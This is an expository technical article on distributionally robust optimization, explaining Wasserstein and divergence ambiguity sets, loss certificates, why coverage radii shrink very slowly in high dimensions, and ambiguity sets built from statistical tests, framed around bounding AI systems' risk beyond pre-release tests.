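# Distributional robustness guarantees in high dimensions and their use in AI safety

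## What an ambiguity set is and what its radius promises

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision, or fitting a model, when the probabilities that govern the outcome are uncertain. It grew out of statistics, operations research and control theory, and is used in areas such as stock control, investment portfolios, power systems and machine learning. The user specifies an ambiguity set, which is a set of probability distributions that might describe the world, works out each option's average loss under the worst distribution in the set, and picks the option with the smallest worst-case average. If the true distribution is in the set, the true average loss is guaranteed to be no higher than this worst-case average.

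AI safety researchers want such a guarantee because pre-release tests do not reliably predict the risk that a general-purpose AI system poses in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) calls this problem the "evaluation gap". Tests measure harm on the inputs that someone thought to try, while a bound over a set of distributions would also limit the average harm on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why a model does worse on new data

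Suppose a developer is training a model to label medical scans as healthy or diseased. Each scan, with its correct label, is a data point of d numbers drawn from an unknown distribution P. The loss measures how badly the model does on a point. The developer wants the model with the lowest average loss under P but has only n independent samples from P. Ordinary training replaces P with the empirical distribution P_n, which gives each sample weight 1/n, and looks for the model with the lowest average loss under P_n.

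For a model fixed in advance, the substitute is right on average, though it may be too high or too low on any one sample. But when the developer uses the same sample to choose among models, the chosen model's average loss on that sample tends to be too low. Suppose that 1,000 candidates all guess at random, independently of one another, so that each is wrong half the time. On 20 labelled scans, the luckiest candidate will probably get at least 17 right. If the developer picks it, its error rate on the sample will be 15 per cent or less, but its error rate on new patients will still be 50 per cent.

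Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) give the general argument in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Choosing the model with the lowest loss on the sample partly fits chance features of that sample, so this lowest loss is, on average over possible samples, no higher than the best loss that someone who knew P could achieve. The chosen model's true loss can't be lower than that best achievable loss, so the model tends to perform worse under P than it did on the sample. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and machine learning researchers call it overfitting. More samples would narrow the gap, but they may be expensive or may not exist yet. DRO instead uses the same sample and changes the objective that training minimises.

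### The worst case over a ball

Write ℓ(θ, x) for the loss of a model with parameters θ at a data point x, and E_R for an average under a distribution R. DRO solves the problem

min over θ of [ max over R in B_ρ(P_n) of E_R[ℓ(θ, x)] ],

where the ambiguity set B_ρ(P_n) contains every distribution R whose distance from P_n is at most ρ. It is a ball in the space of distributions, with P_n at its centre and ρ as its radius. One can read the problem as a game in which the developer commits to a model and a fictitious adversary then picks the distribution that hurts it most. With ρ = 0 the adversary has no choice but P_n, and the problem reduces to ordinary training. If the set instead includes every distribution on the possible data, the adversary can put all the probability on the single worst data point. DRO then coincides with classical robust optimization, which guards against the worst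 outcome however unlikely it is.

The inner maximum can serve as a certificate, meaning a computed upper bound on the model's true average loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, define a certificate's reliability as the probability, over the random draw of the n samples, that the true average loss does not exceed it. A user who permits an error probability η wants a reliability of at least 1 − η. The direct way to get this is to ensure coverage, meaning that the ball contains P, with at least that probability. Under coverage, the adversary's search includes P, so the bound holds for every model at once, even one the developer picked after looking at the data, which is how DRO addresses the optimizer's curse. Coverage is sufficient for a valid certificate but not necessary, since a set can miss P and still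 produce a bound above the true loss.

According to the same paper, a good ambiguity set should be rich enough to contain P with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make the developer needlessly cautious.

Balls around P_n came fairly late. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a seller who must order stock before learning the demand. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Early work mostly used sets like this, which fix the mean, the variance or other moments. Their weakness is that very different distributions can share the same moments. For example, a distribution can put as much as one ninth of its probability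 three standard deviations or more from its mean, while a normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts only about 0.3 per cent there. The first distribution would stay in the set even if a million observations made it wholly implausible.

Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, proposed sets of distributions near a reference distribution, typically the empirical distribution P_n. The user can shrink such a set as data accumulate, so that the problem approaches ordinary optimization under the true distribution P. The early versions assumed that the data could take only finitely many values. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn were among those who used the Wasserstein distance to extend the approach to continuous data.

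### Moving samples and reweighting them

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of sand of total mass 1, and measures how far the sand must travel to turn one pile into another. Suppose the first pile has half its sand at position 0 and half at position 1, while the second has half at 0 and half at 3. The cheapest plan leaves the sand at 0 alone and carries the other half from 1 to 3. Half the sand travels a distance of 2, so the average distance is 1. A worse plan would carry the sand at 0 to 3 and the sand at 1 to 0, for an average of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, which here is 1. In symbols,

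W(R, R′) = min over π of E_π[‖x − x′‖],

where the plan π is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) whose first members follow R and whose second members follow R′. The norm ‖·‖ measures the distance between two data points. It is the user's choice, and a radius of 0.05 has no meaning until the user has made it. (Some authors average a power of the distance and then take the corresponding root. The result is never smaller than W, so the bound derived below also holds for their balls.)

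A φ-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome and takes no account of how far apart the outcomes lie. For distributions over finitely many outcomes, when every outcome possible under R is also possible under P_n, it is

D_φ(R, P_n) = sum over x of P_n(x) · φ(R(x) / P_n(x)),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, so that equal probabilities cost nothing. Take a fair coin as the reference, and compare it with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The two ratios are 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(s) = s ln s − s + 1, which gives about 0.02. For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time it gives about 0.37.

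If the second coin lands on its edge once in a million tosses, the KL divergence is infinite, because the reference coin gives that outcome probability 0. Similarly, P_n gives probability 0 to every data point outside the sample, so any distribution that places weight on a new point is infinitely far from P_n. A KL ball of any finite radius around P_n therefore contains only reweightings of the n observed points.

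Some φ-divergences can be finite even when a distribution puts probability on new points. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann point out that this is true of total variation and of the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped. Under total variation, the φ-divergence with φ(s) = ½|s − 1|, a coin that lands on its edge with probability one in a million is at a distance of one millionth from a fair coin. Much of the DRO literature nonetheless restricts the ambiguity set to reweightings of the existing points, partly because the adversary's problem then has finitely many variables.

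Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe an adversary who reweights the sample, giving more weight to points with above-average loss and less to the rest. When φ is smooth near 1, the loss is bounded and the radius ρ is small, the worst case is approximately the average loss on the sample plus √(2ρV/φ″(1)), where V is the variance of the loss across the sample. If the model does badly on a small group of patients, the adversary will give that group more weight, so training has to account for it. But the worst case can never exceed the largest loss at any observed point, so if no scan in the sample caused a disastrous error, the certificate does not account for scans that would.

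A Wasserstein ball of positive radius includes distributions that put probability where no sample fell. The radius limits how much probability can be moved and how far. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with "black swans", rare and devastating outcomes that do not appear in the data. A KL ball around P_n excludes them, while a Wasserstein ball includes distributions that give them a little probability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also show that if P is continuous, a KL ball around P_n never contains P, whereas a large enough Wasserstein ball can. A guarantee that relies on the ball containing P therefore cannot use a KL ball centred on the raw sample when the data are continuous.

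### From a radius to a bound on loss

To turn a Wasserstein radius into a bound on loss, one needs to know how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data. The Lipschitz constant L of the loss is the largest change in its value per unit change in the data point. Take any distribution R in the ball, and the cheapest plan for turning P_n into R. Each grain of probability travels from some x to some x′, and the loss at its new position differs from the loss at the old one by at most L times the distance travelled. Averaging over all the grains, the average loss changes by at most L times the average distance, which is at most ρ. So for every R in the ball,

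E_R[ℓ] ≤ E_{P_n}[ℓ] + ρL.

*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) contains a short proof along these lines. Kuhn and colleagues derive the bound from a stronger result, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem. By this theorem, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the largest difference in averages that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can produce, so no smaller multiple of the distance would work for all losses.

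Suppose the scan model has an average loss of 0.10 on the sample, the radius is 0.05 and the Lipschitz constant of the loss is 2. Then the average loss is at most 0.10 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.20 on every distribution within 0.05 of the sample. With a Lipschitz constant of 20, the same radius gives a bound of 1.10, which is uninformative for a loss that never exceeds 1. A loss that counts errors, 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, jumps at the model's decision boundary, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

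For a particular model, the true worst case may be lower than the formula's value, but sometimes the two are equal. Blanchet and colleagues cite such a result for linear classifiers, including logistic regression and support vector machines, when the adversary can change the inputs but not the labels. The worst case is then exactly the average loss plus ρ times a norm of the parameter vector θ. Statisticians already used that second term, known as regularization, to curb overfitting.

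The bound applies to the average loss, so a certificate of 0.20 is compatible with severe failures on a minority of inputs. An average travel distance of 0.05 allows every data point to move by 0.05, or a tenth of them to move by 0.5 while the rest stay put. If the loss runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst possible) and has a Lipschitz constant of 2, it could rise from 0 to 1 on that tenth while the overall average rose by only 0.10.

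### Sampling error and distribution shift

The bound does not depend on why a distribution differs from P_n. In practice, the difference comes from sampling error or distribution shift. Sampling error is the gap between P_n and P. For example, a few thousand scans from one hospital represent that hospital's patients imperfectly. Distribution shift is the gap between P and the distribution Q of the data on which the model is used, for instance at a second hospital with a different scanner. Blanchet and colleagues separate the two and present DRO as a remedy for both, because in both cases the mismatch arises after the developer has chosen a model. They assign corrupted training data, where the corruption occurs before the model is chosen, to the separate field of robust statistics.

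A single radius can absorb both gaps, since Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality:

W(Q, P_n) ≤ W(Q, P) + W(P, P_n).

If sampling error accounts for at most 0.03 and shift for at most 0.02, then a radius of 0.05 covers Q, and the scan model's certificate of 0.20 holds at the second hospital. If sampling error alone might reach 0.05, the same radius leaves no allowance for shift, so the certificate holds for the first hospital but may fail at the second.

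Authors differ on what the radius protects against. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues interpret it as "the maximum estimation error against which we seek protection", which refers to sampling error. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) describes it as a transport budget that covers both sampling error and moderate shifts, provided the test distribution lies in the ball.

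That condition is much harder to justify for shift than for sampling error. Given n, d and some assumptions about P, probability theory bounds how far P_n is likely to fall from P, although the bound shrinks very slowly with n when d is large. Statisticians also have several methods for setting ρ from the sample. But no number of samples from P is enough to determine how far Q lies from P. Someone has to supply that distance from knowledge of the deployment or from data gathered there.

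Robust training does not remove this need. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* also gives a guarantee for how ordinary training on P_n performs under shift, provided that Q lies within a known distance of P. The protection comes from the limits on distance and sensitivity. DRO adds a search for a model with a lower worst-case loss.

Choosing a very large radius does not solve the problem either. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) notes that under shift the DRO radius must be large enough for the set to contain the shifted distribution, and *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) works through an example of the drawback. A larger radius leaves less of the shift outside the ball, but it also increases the penalty that DRO adds to the loss. For the scan model, allowing for a further shift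 of 0.10 would raise the radius to 0.15 and the certificate from 0.20 to 0.40, even if the second hospital's patients were no different from the first's.

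## The demand that the set contain the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn based their guarantees on the set containing the true distribution with probability at least 1 − η, and some control engineers still do the same. In high dimensions this requires a large radius, which shrinks very slowly as the developer collects more samples.

### One event that covers every model

The proof that coverage makes the certificate valid for every model is short, and it extends to every loss as well. Let C be the event that B_ρ(P_n) contains P, and suppose that ρ is large enough for C to have probability at least 1 − η. Whenever C occurs, P is one of the distributions the adversary may choose, so

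E_P[ℓ(θ, x)] ≤ max over R in B_ρ(P_n) of E_R[ℓ(θ, x)]

for every parameter vector θ and every loss ℓ. Whether C occurs depends only on P and the samples, and neither θ nor ℓ plays any part in it. So with probability at least 1 − η the inequality holds for all models and all losses together. That includes the model DRO itself picks, for which the right-hand side is the smallest worst-case loss that DRO could find.

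It matters that the inequality holds for all of them together. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate models and computes a separate bound for each, with a method that fails 5 per cent of the time. About 50 of the bounds will be too low, and if the developer picks the candidate with the lowest bound, it may well be one of those 50. The usual remedy is to raise every bound by an amount that grows with the number of candidates or, for infinite families, with some measure of the family's complexity. In their 2024 survey, Kuhn and colleagues point out that coverage makes this unnecessary, because the guarantee depends only on the ambiguity set. A neural network with billions of parameters needs no larger radius than a straight line. The developer can even apply the certificate to a loss devised after the samples were collected.

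A certificate can be valid for every loss and still be useless for some. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give two examples in which P puts all its probability on the point 0, so P_n equals P at every sample size. In the first, the loss is 0 at the point 0 and 1 at every point just above it. The true average loss is 0, but the adversary can move all the probability up by a tiny amount, so the worst case is 1 for any positive radius ρ. In the second, the loss is x². The adversary moves a probability of ρ/m out to a distance of m, which uses up the budget ρ, and the average loss becomes (ρ/m) × m² = ρm. Since m can be arbitrarily large, the worst case is infinite.

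Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that if the loss has no upward jumps of this sort and grows at most in proportion to distance, the certificate converges to the best loss achievable with knowledge of P, so requiring the ball to contain P does not loosen the certificate in the limit of unlimited data. They let the error probability η fall as the sample grows, for instance as exp(−√n). Because these probabilities have a finite sum, the ball fails to contain P only finitely many times as n increases, and the radius still tends to 0.

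This approach suits control engineering, where designers want to state how likely a controller is to keep a physical system within limits. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) concerns controllers that plan ahead using recorded data. It derives a radius at which the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. The bound on the controller's cost and the limits on constraint violations then hold with at least that probability.

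*Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) relies on the fact that coverage does not depend on how the designer arrives at the controller. Its method tunes the distance during training, using a matrix Λ that counts movement in some directions more than in others. No length can grow by more than the matrix's largest stretching factor, so multiplying the radius by that factor preserves coverage, whichever matrix the training produces.

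### The radius that coverage requires

To choose such a radius, one needs a bound on how far P_n is likely to fall from P. The standard one comes from Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. In the version that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use, it assumes that P has light tails, meaning that for some exponent a > 1 the average

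A = E_P[exp(‖x‖^a)]

is finite. Bounded data, such as pixel intensities, always meet this condition. So does a normal distribution, for a suitable a, but a distribution whose tails fall off as a power of the distance does not. Under the assumption, for every n and every dimension d other than 2,

Pr[W(P, P_n) ≥ ρ] ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ n ρ^max(d,2)) if ρ ≤ 1,

Pr[W(P, P_n) ≥ ρ] ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ n ρ^a) if ρ > 1,

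where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on a, A and d. (A similar but messier bound holds for d = 2.)

The left-hand side is the probability that the ball fails to cover P, give or take the boundary case. Setting the first bound equal to η and taking logarithms gives c₂ n ρ^max(d,2) = log(c₁/η), and therefore

ρ = (log(c₁/η) / (c₂ n))^(1/max(d,2)).

This is the radius when n is at least log(c₁/η)/c₂. For smaller n, the second bound applies and the exponent is 1/a. The resulting ball is a confidence set for P, much like the set of hypotheses that a statistical test would not reject.

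In one dimension, the radius falls as 1/√n, so halving it requires four times as much data. When the dimension d exceeds 2, the radius falls as n^(−1/d), so halving it requires 2^d times as much data. The factor is 8 for d = 3, 1,024 for d = 10 and about 1.3 × 10^30 for d = 100.

The permitted error probability η is under the same root, so it also has little effect on the radius in high dimensions. If c₁ = 1, for example, lowering η from 0.05 to one in a million makes the logarithm about 4.6 times larger, but when d = 100 the radius grows by only 1.5 per cent. A developer can therefore ask for much more confidence without enlarging the set much, and would shrink it very little by settling for less.

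The tails of P have little to do with the slow rate. Fournier and Guillin work out a case in which the density falls off as a power of the distance, so that a mass of roughly 1/n lies further out than n^(1/q), for some q > 1. A sample of n points has a fair chance of missing that region. When it does, a mass of about 1/n lies at a distance of about n^(1/q) from the samples, which adds about n^(1/q)/n to the Wasserstein distance. For q = 4 this is n^(−3/4), which shrinks far faster than n^(−1/d) when d is large. Heavy tails do make very bad samples more common, since the probability of one then falls as a power of n instead of exponentially.

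The constants are a more practical difficulty. A depends on the unknown P, so the user must bound A from outside knowledge. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists this dependence among the drawbacks of coverage radii. It is not a serious obstacle when the data have known bounds, because those bounds also limit A.

### Why no better proof can remove the slow rate

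The upper bound shrinks slowly because P really is that far from P_n, not because the proof is weak. Richard Dudley showed in the late 1960s that if P has a density on d-dimensional space, the average of W(P, P_n) is at least a constant times n^(−1/d). For d > 2 and bounded data, he also proved an upper bound of the same order, so the rate is exact.

The lower bound follows from comparing volumes. Any plan for turning P into P_n must move all of P's probability to the n sample points, and all of it travels at least as far as the nearest sample. W(P, P_n) is therefore at least the average distance from a random point drawn from P to its nearest sample. That distance is small only if small balls around the n samples fill most of the space where P has its mass. In high dimensions they can't, because the volume of a ball shrinks as the d-th power of its radius.

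Take P to be uniform on the unit cube with d = 100, and measure distance in the ordinary Euclidean way. A ball of radius r has volume V r^100, where

V = π^50 / 50! ≈ 2.37 × 10^−40.

Balls of radius r around n samples therefore occupy at most a fraction n V r^100 of the cube. This fraction reaches 1 at the radius

r* = (nV)^(−1/100).

For n = 10^6, nV is 2.37 × 10^−34 and r* is 2.169. At any smaller radius the balls leave part of the cube uncovered, and that part quickly grows to nearly the whole cube as the radius shrinks. At r = 2.0, the balls cover at most (2.0/2.169)^100 of the cube, or about 0.03 per cent.

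To get the average distance to the nearest sample, integrate over r the probability that the distance exceeds r. This gives at least

∫ from 0 to r* of (1 − (r/r*)^100) dr = r* × 100/101.

For a million samples, r* is 2.169 and the bound is 2.169 × 100/101 ≈ 2.15. With a million times more data (10^12 samples), r* is 1.889 and the bound is 1.87, which is 13 per cent lower.

The squared difference between two random points in the cube averages 1/6 in each coordinate, so their squared distance averages 100/6 ≈ 16.7, and they typically lie about 4.1 apart. The nearest of a million samples is thus, on average, more than half as far away as a random point. The squared distance from the centre of the cube to a random point averages 100/12 ≈ 8.33, so the average distance is at most 2.89. A ball of radius 2.89 around a point mass at the centre therefore contains P without any data. A million samples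 can reduce the necessary radius by at most about a quarter.

A radius this large makes the Lipschitz certificate useless. The certificate adds ρL to the average loss on the sample, and with the scan model's Lipschitz constant of 2, ρL would be at least 4.3, while the loss itself never exceeds 1. Rescaling the data does not help, because it changes ρ and L by inverse factors and leaves ρL the same. That product is more than half of the largest difference in loss that L allows between two points a typical distance apart. The developer would need more than 10^169 samples to reduce the radius to 0.05, the value in the scan example.

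The volume argument does not depend on the samples being random. For this P, every set of a million points lies at least 2.15 away, so a ball of radius 2.1 around P_n cannot contain P. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove a general version by counting how many small balls it takes to cover most of P. Their bound applies to any distribution on n points, with any positions and weights. Even someone who knew P exactly and placed the points optimally could not beat the n^(−1/d) rate. They find it surprising that random samples, in many cases, match the optimal placement up to a constant factor.

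P does not have to be uniform either. If its density never exceeds M, the same calculation works with nM in place of n. For example, if P had a density of 10^6 on a millionth of the cube's volume, its distance from a million samples would still be at least 1.87. But the argument requires P to have a density. Data that vary in only a few directions have no density in the full space, so the distance can be much smaller for them.

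The demand for coverage is reasonable in low dimensions. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, derives explicit upper bounds on the average of W(P, P_n) and notes that applied scientists need actual values for the constants. The table compares some of these bounds with the volume bound for a uniform P. The distance between two points is their largest difference in any one coordinate, so no two points of the unit cube are more than 1 apart.

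| Dimension d | Least possible W(P, P_n) for uniform P, n = 10^6 | Fournier's bound on the average W(P, P_n), n = 10^6 | Extra data needed to halve Fournier's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 8 times |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.13 | 32 times |
| 9 | 0.097 | 0.39 | 512 times |
| 100 | 0.43 | 1.72 | 1.3 × 10^30 times |

With three uncertain quantities, a million samples give a small radius. With nine, the upper bound is more than a third of the cube's width. With 100, it exceeds the largest possible distance, so it is vacuous.

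### A stable distance is not a small one

Probability theorists use "concentration" for two kinds of bound on W(P, P_n), which *Convergence of Adapted Empirical Measures* (2022) distinguishes in its literature review. Most papers, including Fournier and Guillin's, bound the probability that the distance is far above zero, while a few bound the probability that it is far from its mean.

The distance stays very close to its mean in any dimension. Replacing one of the n samples moves a mass of 1/n by at most the diameter D of the space, so it changes W(P, P_n) by at most D/n. When no single sample can have much influence, large deviations are very unlikely. Weed and Bach derive a bound that, for a space of diameter D, becomes

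Pr[W(P, P_n) ≥ mean + t] ≤ exp(−2nt²/D²).

The dimension affects the exponent only through D. The 100-dimensional unit cube has a Euclidean diameter of √100 = 10, so for a million samples the right-hand side is exp(−20,000 t²). The distance therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its mean by more than 0.012, and at most a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it by more than 0.026.

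But the mean itself is at least 2.15. If many developers each drew their own million samples, nearly all of their samples would lie at almost the same large distance from P. Collecting 100 times as much data makes the permitted fluctuation t ten times smaller but reduces the factor n^(−1/100) by only 4.5 per cent. The mean accounts for almost all of the radius that coverage requires, so the choice of η hardly affects that radius.

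In high dimensions, Fournier and Guillin's bound on the failure probability, c₁ exp(−c₂ n ρ^d), can require a very large n to be useful, even though it shrinks exponentially in n for a fixed ρ. At ρ = 0.5 and d = 100, ρ^d is about 8 × 10^−31, so unless c₂ is enormous, the exponent stays close to zero and the bound remains uninformative until n approaches 10^30.

### How much of the radius is unnecessary

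Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who proposed this radius, do not recommend it because in practice it "yields over-conservative solutions". The constants from Fournier and Guillin's proof are so cautious that the ball misses P far less often than η permits. The formula also uses only the number of samples, not their values. Even when the ball misses P, the worst-case loss may still lie above the best loss achievable under P. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise using cross-validation or the bootstrap instead, which reuse the sample to estimate how large the radius needs to be.

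The cube example shows how much the bound could improve with better constants. For a million samples in 100 dimensions, Fournier's bound, converted to Euclidean distance, is about 17.2. The cube's diameter is only 10, so a ball of that radius contains every distribution on the cube, and DRO reduces to guarding against the single worst point in the cube. The bound does not fall below 10 until n passes 10^29. Matching each sample with random points of P, regardless of where they lie, gives an average distance of about 4.1, and the best transport plan can do no worse on average. The true mean therefore lies between 2.15 and 4.1, which makes the theoretical value four to eight times too large. Fournier makes a similar comparison for a ball of diameter 1, finds the Euclidean constants at most about 15 times too large in dimensions 8 and above, and hopes that even this estimate is pessimistic.

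Sharper constants could remove that excess, but they could not take the radius below 2.15. Fitting the radius to the sample can't do so either if the ball must contain P, because every sample of a million points is at least that far from P. Only one of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's observations, the one about balls that miss P, allows a small radius around P_n. Using such a radius means giving up coverage, and with it the proof that made the certificate valid for every model and loss. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that a radius chosen by a heuristic carries no guarantee that the ball contains P. The developer therefore needs some other argument for the certificate.

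A developer can also keep coverage and move the centre of the ball. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, observes that the proof does not require the ball to be centred at P_n. The centre can be any estimate of P, including the output of a predictive model, as long as its distance from P can be bounded with probability at least 1 − η. A smooth estimate is not confined to n points, so the volume argument does not apply to it. If the developer knew that P was uniform on the cube, for example, they could centre the ball at P and set the radius to 0.

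In that case the estimate is close to P because of prior knowledge, not because of the sample. Without that knowledge, the developer still has to show that the estimate is close to P in 100 dimensions. To keep the optimization tractable, Guo replaces the predictive distribution with a finite list of weighted scenarios, and the resulting error adds to the radius. The volume argument can then apply again, because a centre made of a million scenarios is at least 2.15 away from the uniform distribution, just as a million samples would be. In Guo's experiments on stock ordering and investment portfolios, learned and calibrated sets could make the guarantees more reliable, but they did not consistently give smaller radii or better decisions.

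## Ambiguity sets as statistical tests

Every rule that produces an ambiguity set with a known probability of containing P corresponds to a statistical hypothesis test. Coverage is so hard to achieve in high dimensions because the test has to check a number of unknown probabilities that grows exponentially with d. A certificate concerns only the average loss, so some statisticians argue that the radius need only be large enough for a test of that one number.

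### From tests to sets and back

A test takes the n samples and a candidate distribution R, and either rejects R or does not. It has level η if it rejects the true distribution P with probability at most η, whatever P is. The test's confidence region is the set of all R that it does not reject. This region excludes P only when the test wrongly rejects P, so it contains P with probability at least 1 − η. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) uses such regions to construct robust decisions.

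Suppose 100 tosses of a coin give 60 heads. Pearson's chi-square test compares a candidate heads probability r with the observed 0.6 by computing 100 × (r − 0.6)² / (r(1 − r)). At η = 0.05 it rejects r if the result exceeds 3.84. A fair coin scores 4, so the test narrowly rejects it. The test does not reject values of r from about 0.502 to 0.691, and the coins with those probabilities form the ambiguity set.

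Conversely, any rule that produces a set with coverage 1 − η defines a test of level η, which rejects R whenever R lies outside the set. A Wasserstein ball with Fournier and Guillin's radius ρ is thus the confidence region of the test that rejects R when W(R, P_n) exceeds ρ. In *Robust Sample Average Approximation*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) use this connection to reinterpret earlier ambiguity sets whose inventors had not mentioned tests.

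They also show that the test's level determines the guarantee at a given sample size. Convergence to the best achievable loss depends on whether the test is consistent, meaning that with enough data it rejects every wrong distribution. A test that checks only the mean and covariance is not consistent, so its set never shrinks to P.

*Data-Driven Robust Optimization* pairs tests with assumptions about P. These are some of the resulting sets:

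| Assumption about P | Test | Distributions R in the set |
|---|---|---|
| m possible outcomes, all known | Pearson's chi-square test | Those for which n times the sum of (R(x) − P_n(x))²/R(x) is below a threshold |
| m possible outcomes, all known | G test | Those for which the KL divergence of P_n from R is below a threshold |
| Independent coordinates with known bounds | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each coordinate | Products of one-dimensional distributions whose cumulative probabilities stay within a fixed gap of the sample's |
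| Known bounds, coordinates possibly dependent | Quantile test on each coordinate | Those whose extreme quantiles in each coordinate lie between two of the sorted samples |
| No particular structure | Linear-convex-ordering test | Those for which the average of max(a·x − b, 0) is not much above the sample's for any direction a and cut-off b, and the average squared length is not much below it |
| No particular structure | Test of mean and covariance | Those whose mean and covariance are close to the sample's |

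High dimensions cause little difficulty for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov set. To keep the overall level at η, the user tests each of the d coordinates at the stricter level 1 − (1 − η)^(1/d). For a million samples and η = 0.05, the permitted gap in cumulative probability is about 0.0014 when d = 1 and 0.0020 when d = 100. But the set copes with high dimensions mostly because it assumes that the coordinates are independent. Neighbouring pixels in a medical scan are correlated, so the set excludes the true distribution of scans.

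The quantile test doesn't require independence, but it doesn't constrain how the coordinates depend on one another, so the adversary can make them all extreme at once, however much data the user collects. To get a set that shrinks to P without assuming any structure, the user must test the whole joint distribution.

### Counting degrees of freedom

The simplest such test divides the data space into m cells and compares the cell probabilities under R with the observed frequencies. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, give the radius for any φ-divergence whose φ is smooth near 1. They rely on a classical result: as n grows, the quantity

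2n · D_φ(P, P_n) / φ″(1)

approaches a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of m − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. There are m − 1 of them because the cell probabilities add up to 1, so any m − 1 determine the last. For coverage of 1 − η, the radius is therefore

ρ = φ″(1) · χ²(m − 1, 1 − η) / (2n),

where χ²(k, 1 − η) is the value that a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom exceeds with probability η.

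Suppose each data point has six coordinates and the user divides each axis into ten bins, giving m = 10^6 cells. The 95 per cent quantile of the chi-squared distribution with 999,999 degrees of freedom is about 1,002,300. With ten million samples and φ″(1) = 1, the radius is 1,002,300 / (2 × 10^7), or about 0.05. If a model is wrong on 10 per cent of the samples, a ball of this radius raises the certificate to about 20 per cent.

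A chi-square variable's mean equals its degrees of freedom, so for large m the radius is roughly m/(2n). Ten axes give 10^10 cells, so keeping the radius at 0.05 would take 10^11 samples.

Binning adds a further error, because the test limits the probability of each cell but not where in the cell that probability lies. A loss with Lipschitz constant L can therefore exceed the binned calculation by up to L times the cell's diameter. Narrower bins reduce this error but increase m. With bins of width h on the unit cube, m is h^(−d), the binning error is proportional to h, and the margin for sampling error is proportional to √(m/n). The two terms are of the same order when h is about n^(−1/(d+2)), which in high dimensions is nearly the same slow rate as for the Wasserstein radius.

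Ben-Tal and colleagues show that if P belongs to a family with k unknown parameters, a ball around the fitted member of the family needs a chi-square quantile with only k degrees of freedom. A six-dimensional normal distribution has six means and 21 variances and covariances, so k is 27. The 95 per cent quantile for 27 degrees of freedom is 40.1, so ten million samples would give a radius of 0.000002 instead of 0.05. The smaller ball is valid only if P is normal.

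### Testing only the average loss

Another way to reduce the degrees of freedom is to test only the quantity the user needs to bound. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* contains a similar idea about sets of outcomes. A constraint can hold with probability 0.95 even if the outcomes it was designed for have a much lower total probability, because it may also hold at many other outcomes. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) applies the same reasoning to sets of distributions. A user who needs to bound one average loss has one unknown number to test, so Lam uses one degree of freedom however many cells there are.

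Lam simulated a seller who orders 30 units before learning the demand, which could take k values. In each of 1,000 runs, Lam drew 30 observations of demand and checked whether the true expected loss lay between the smallest and largest average losses over the ball. This interval was meant to contain the true value in 95 per cent of runs. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, it did so in 99.6 per cent of runs for k = 5 and in all of them for k = 10. With one degree of freedom, the figures were 94.1 and 94.4 per cent.

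The smaller balls often miss the true distribution. By the chi-square approximation, they contain it about 57 per cent of the time for k = 5 and 8 per cent for k = 10. They never contain it when demand is continuous, because Lam's ball contains only reweightings of the sample. Even then, the interval contained the true expected loss in 91.9 per cent of runs with 20 observations and 94.4 per cent with 80. This is possible because a valid upper bound requires only that some distribution in the ball has an average loss at least as high as P's.

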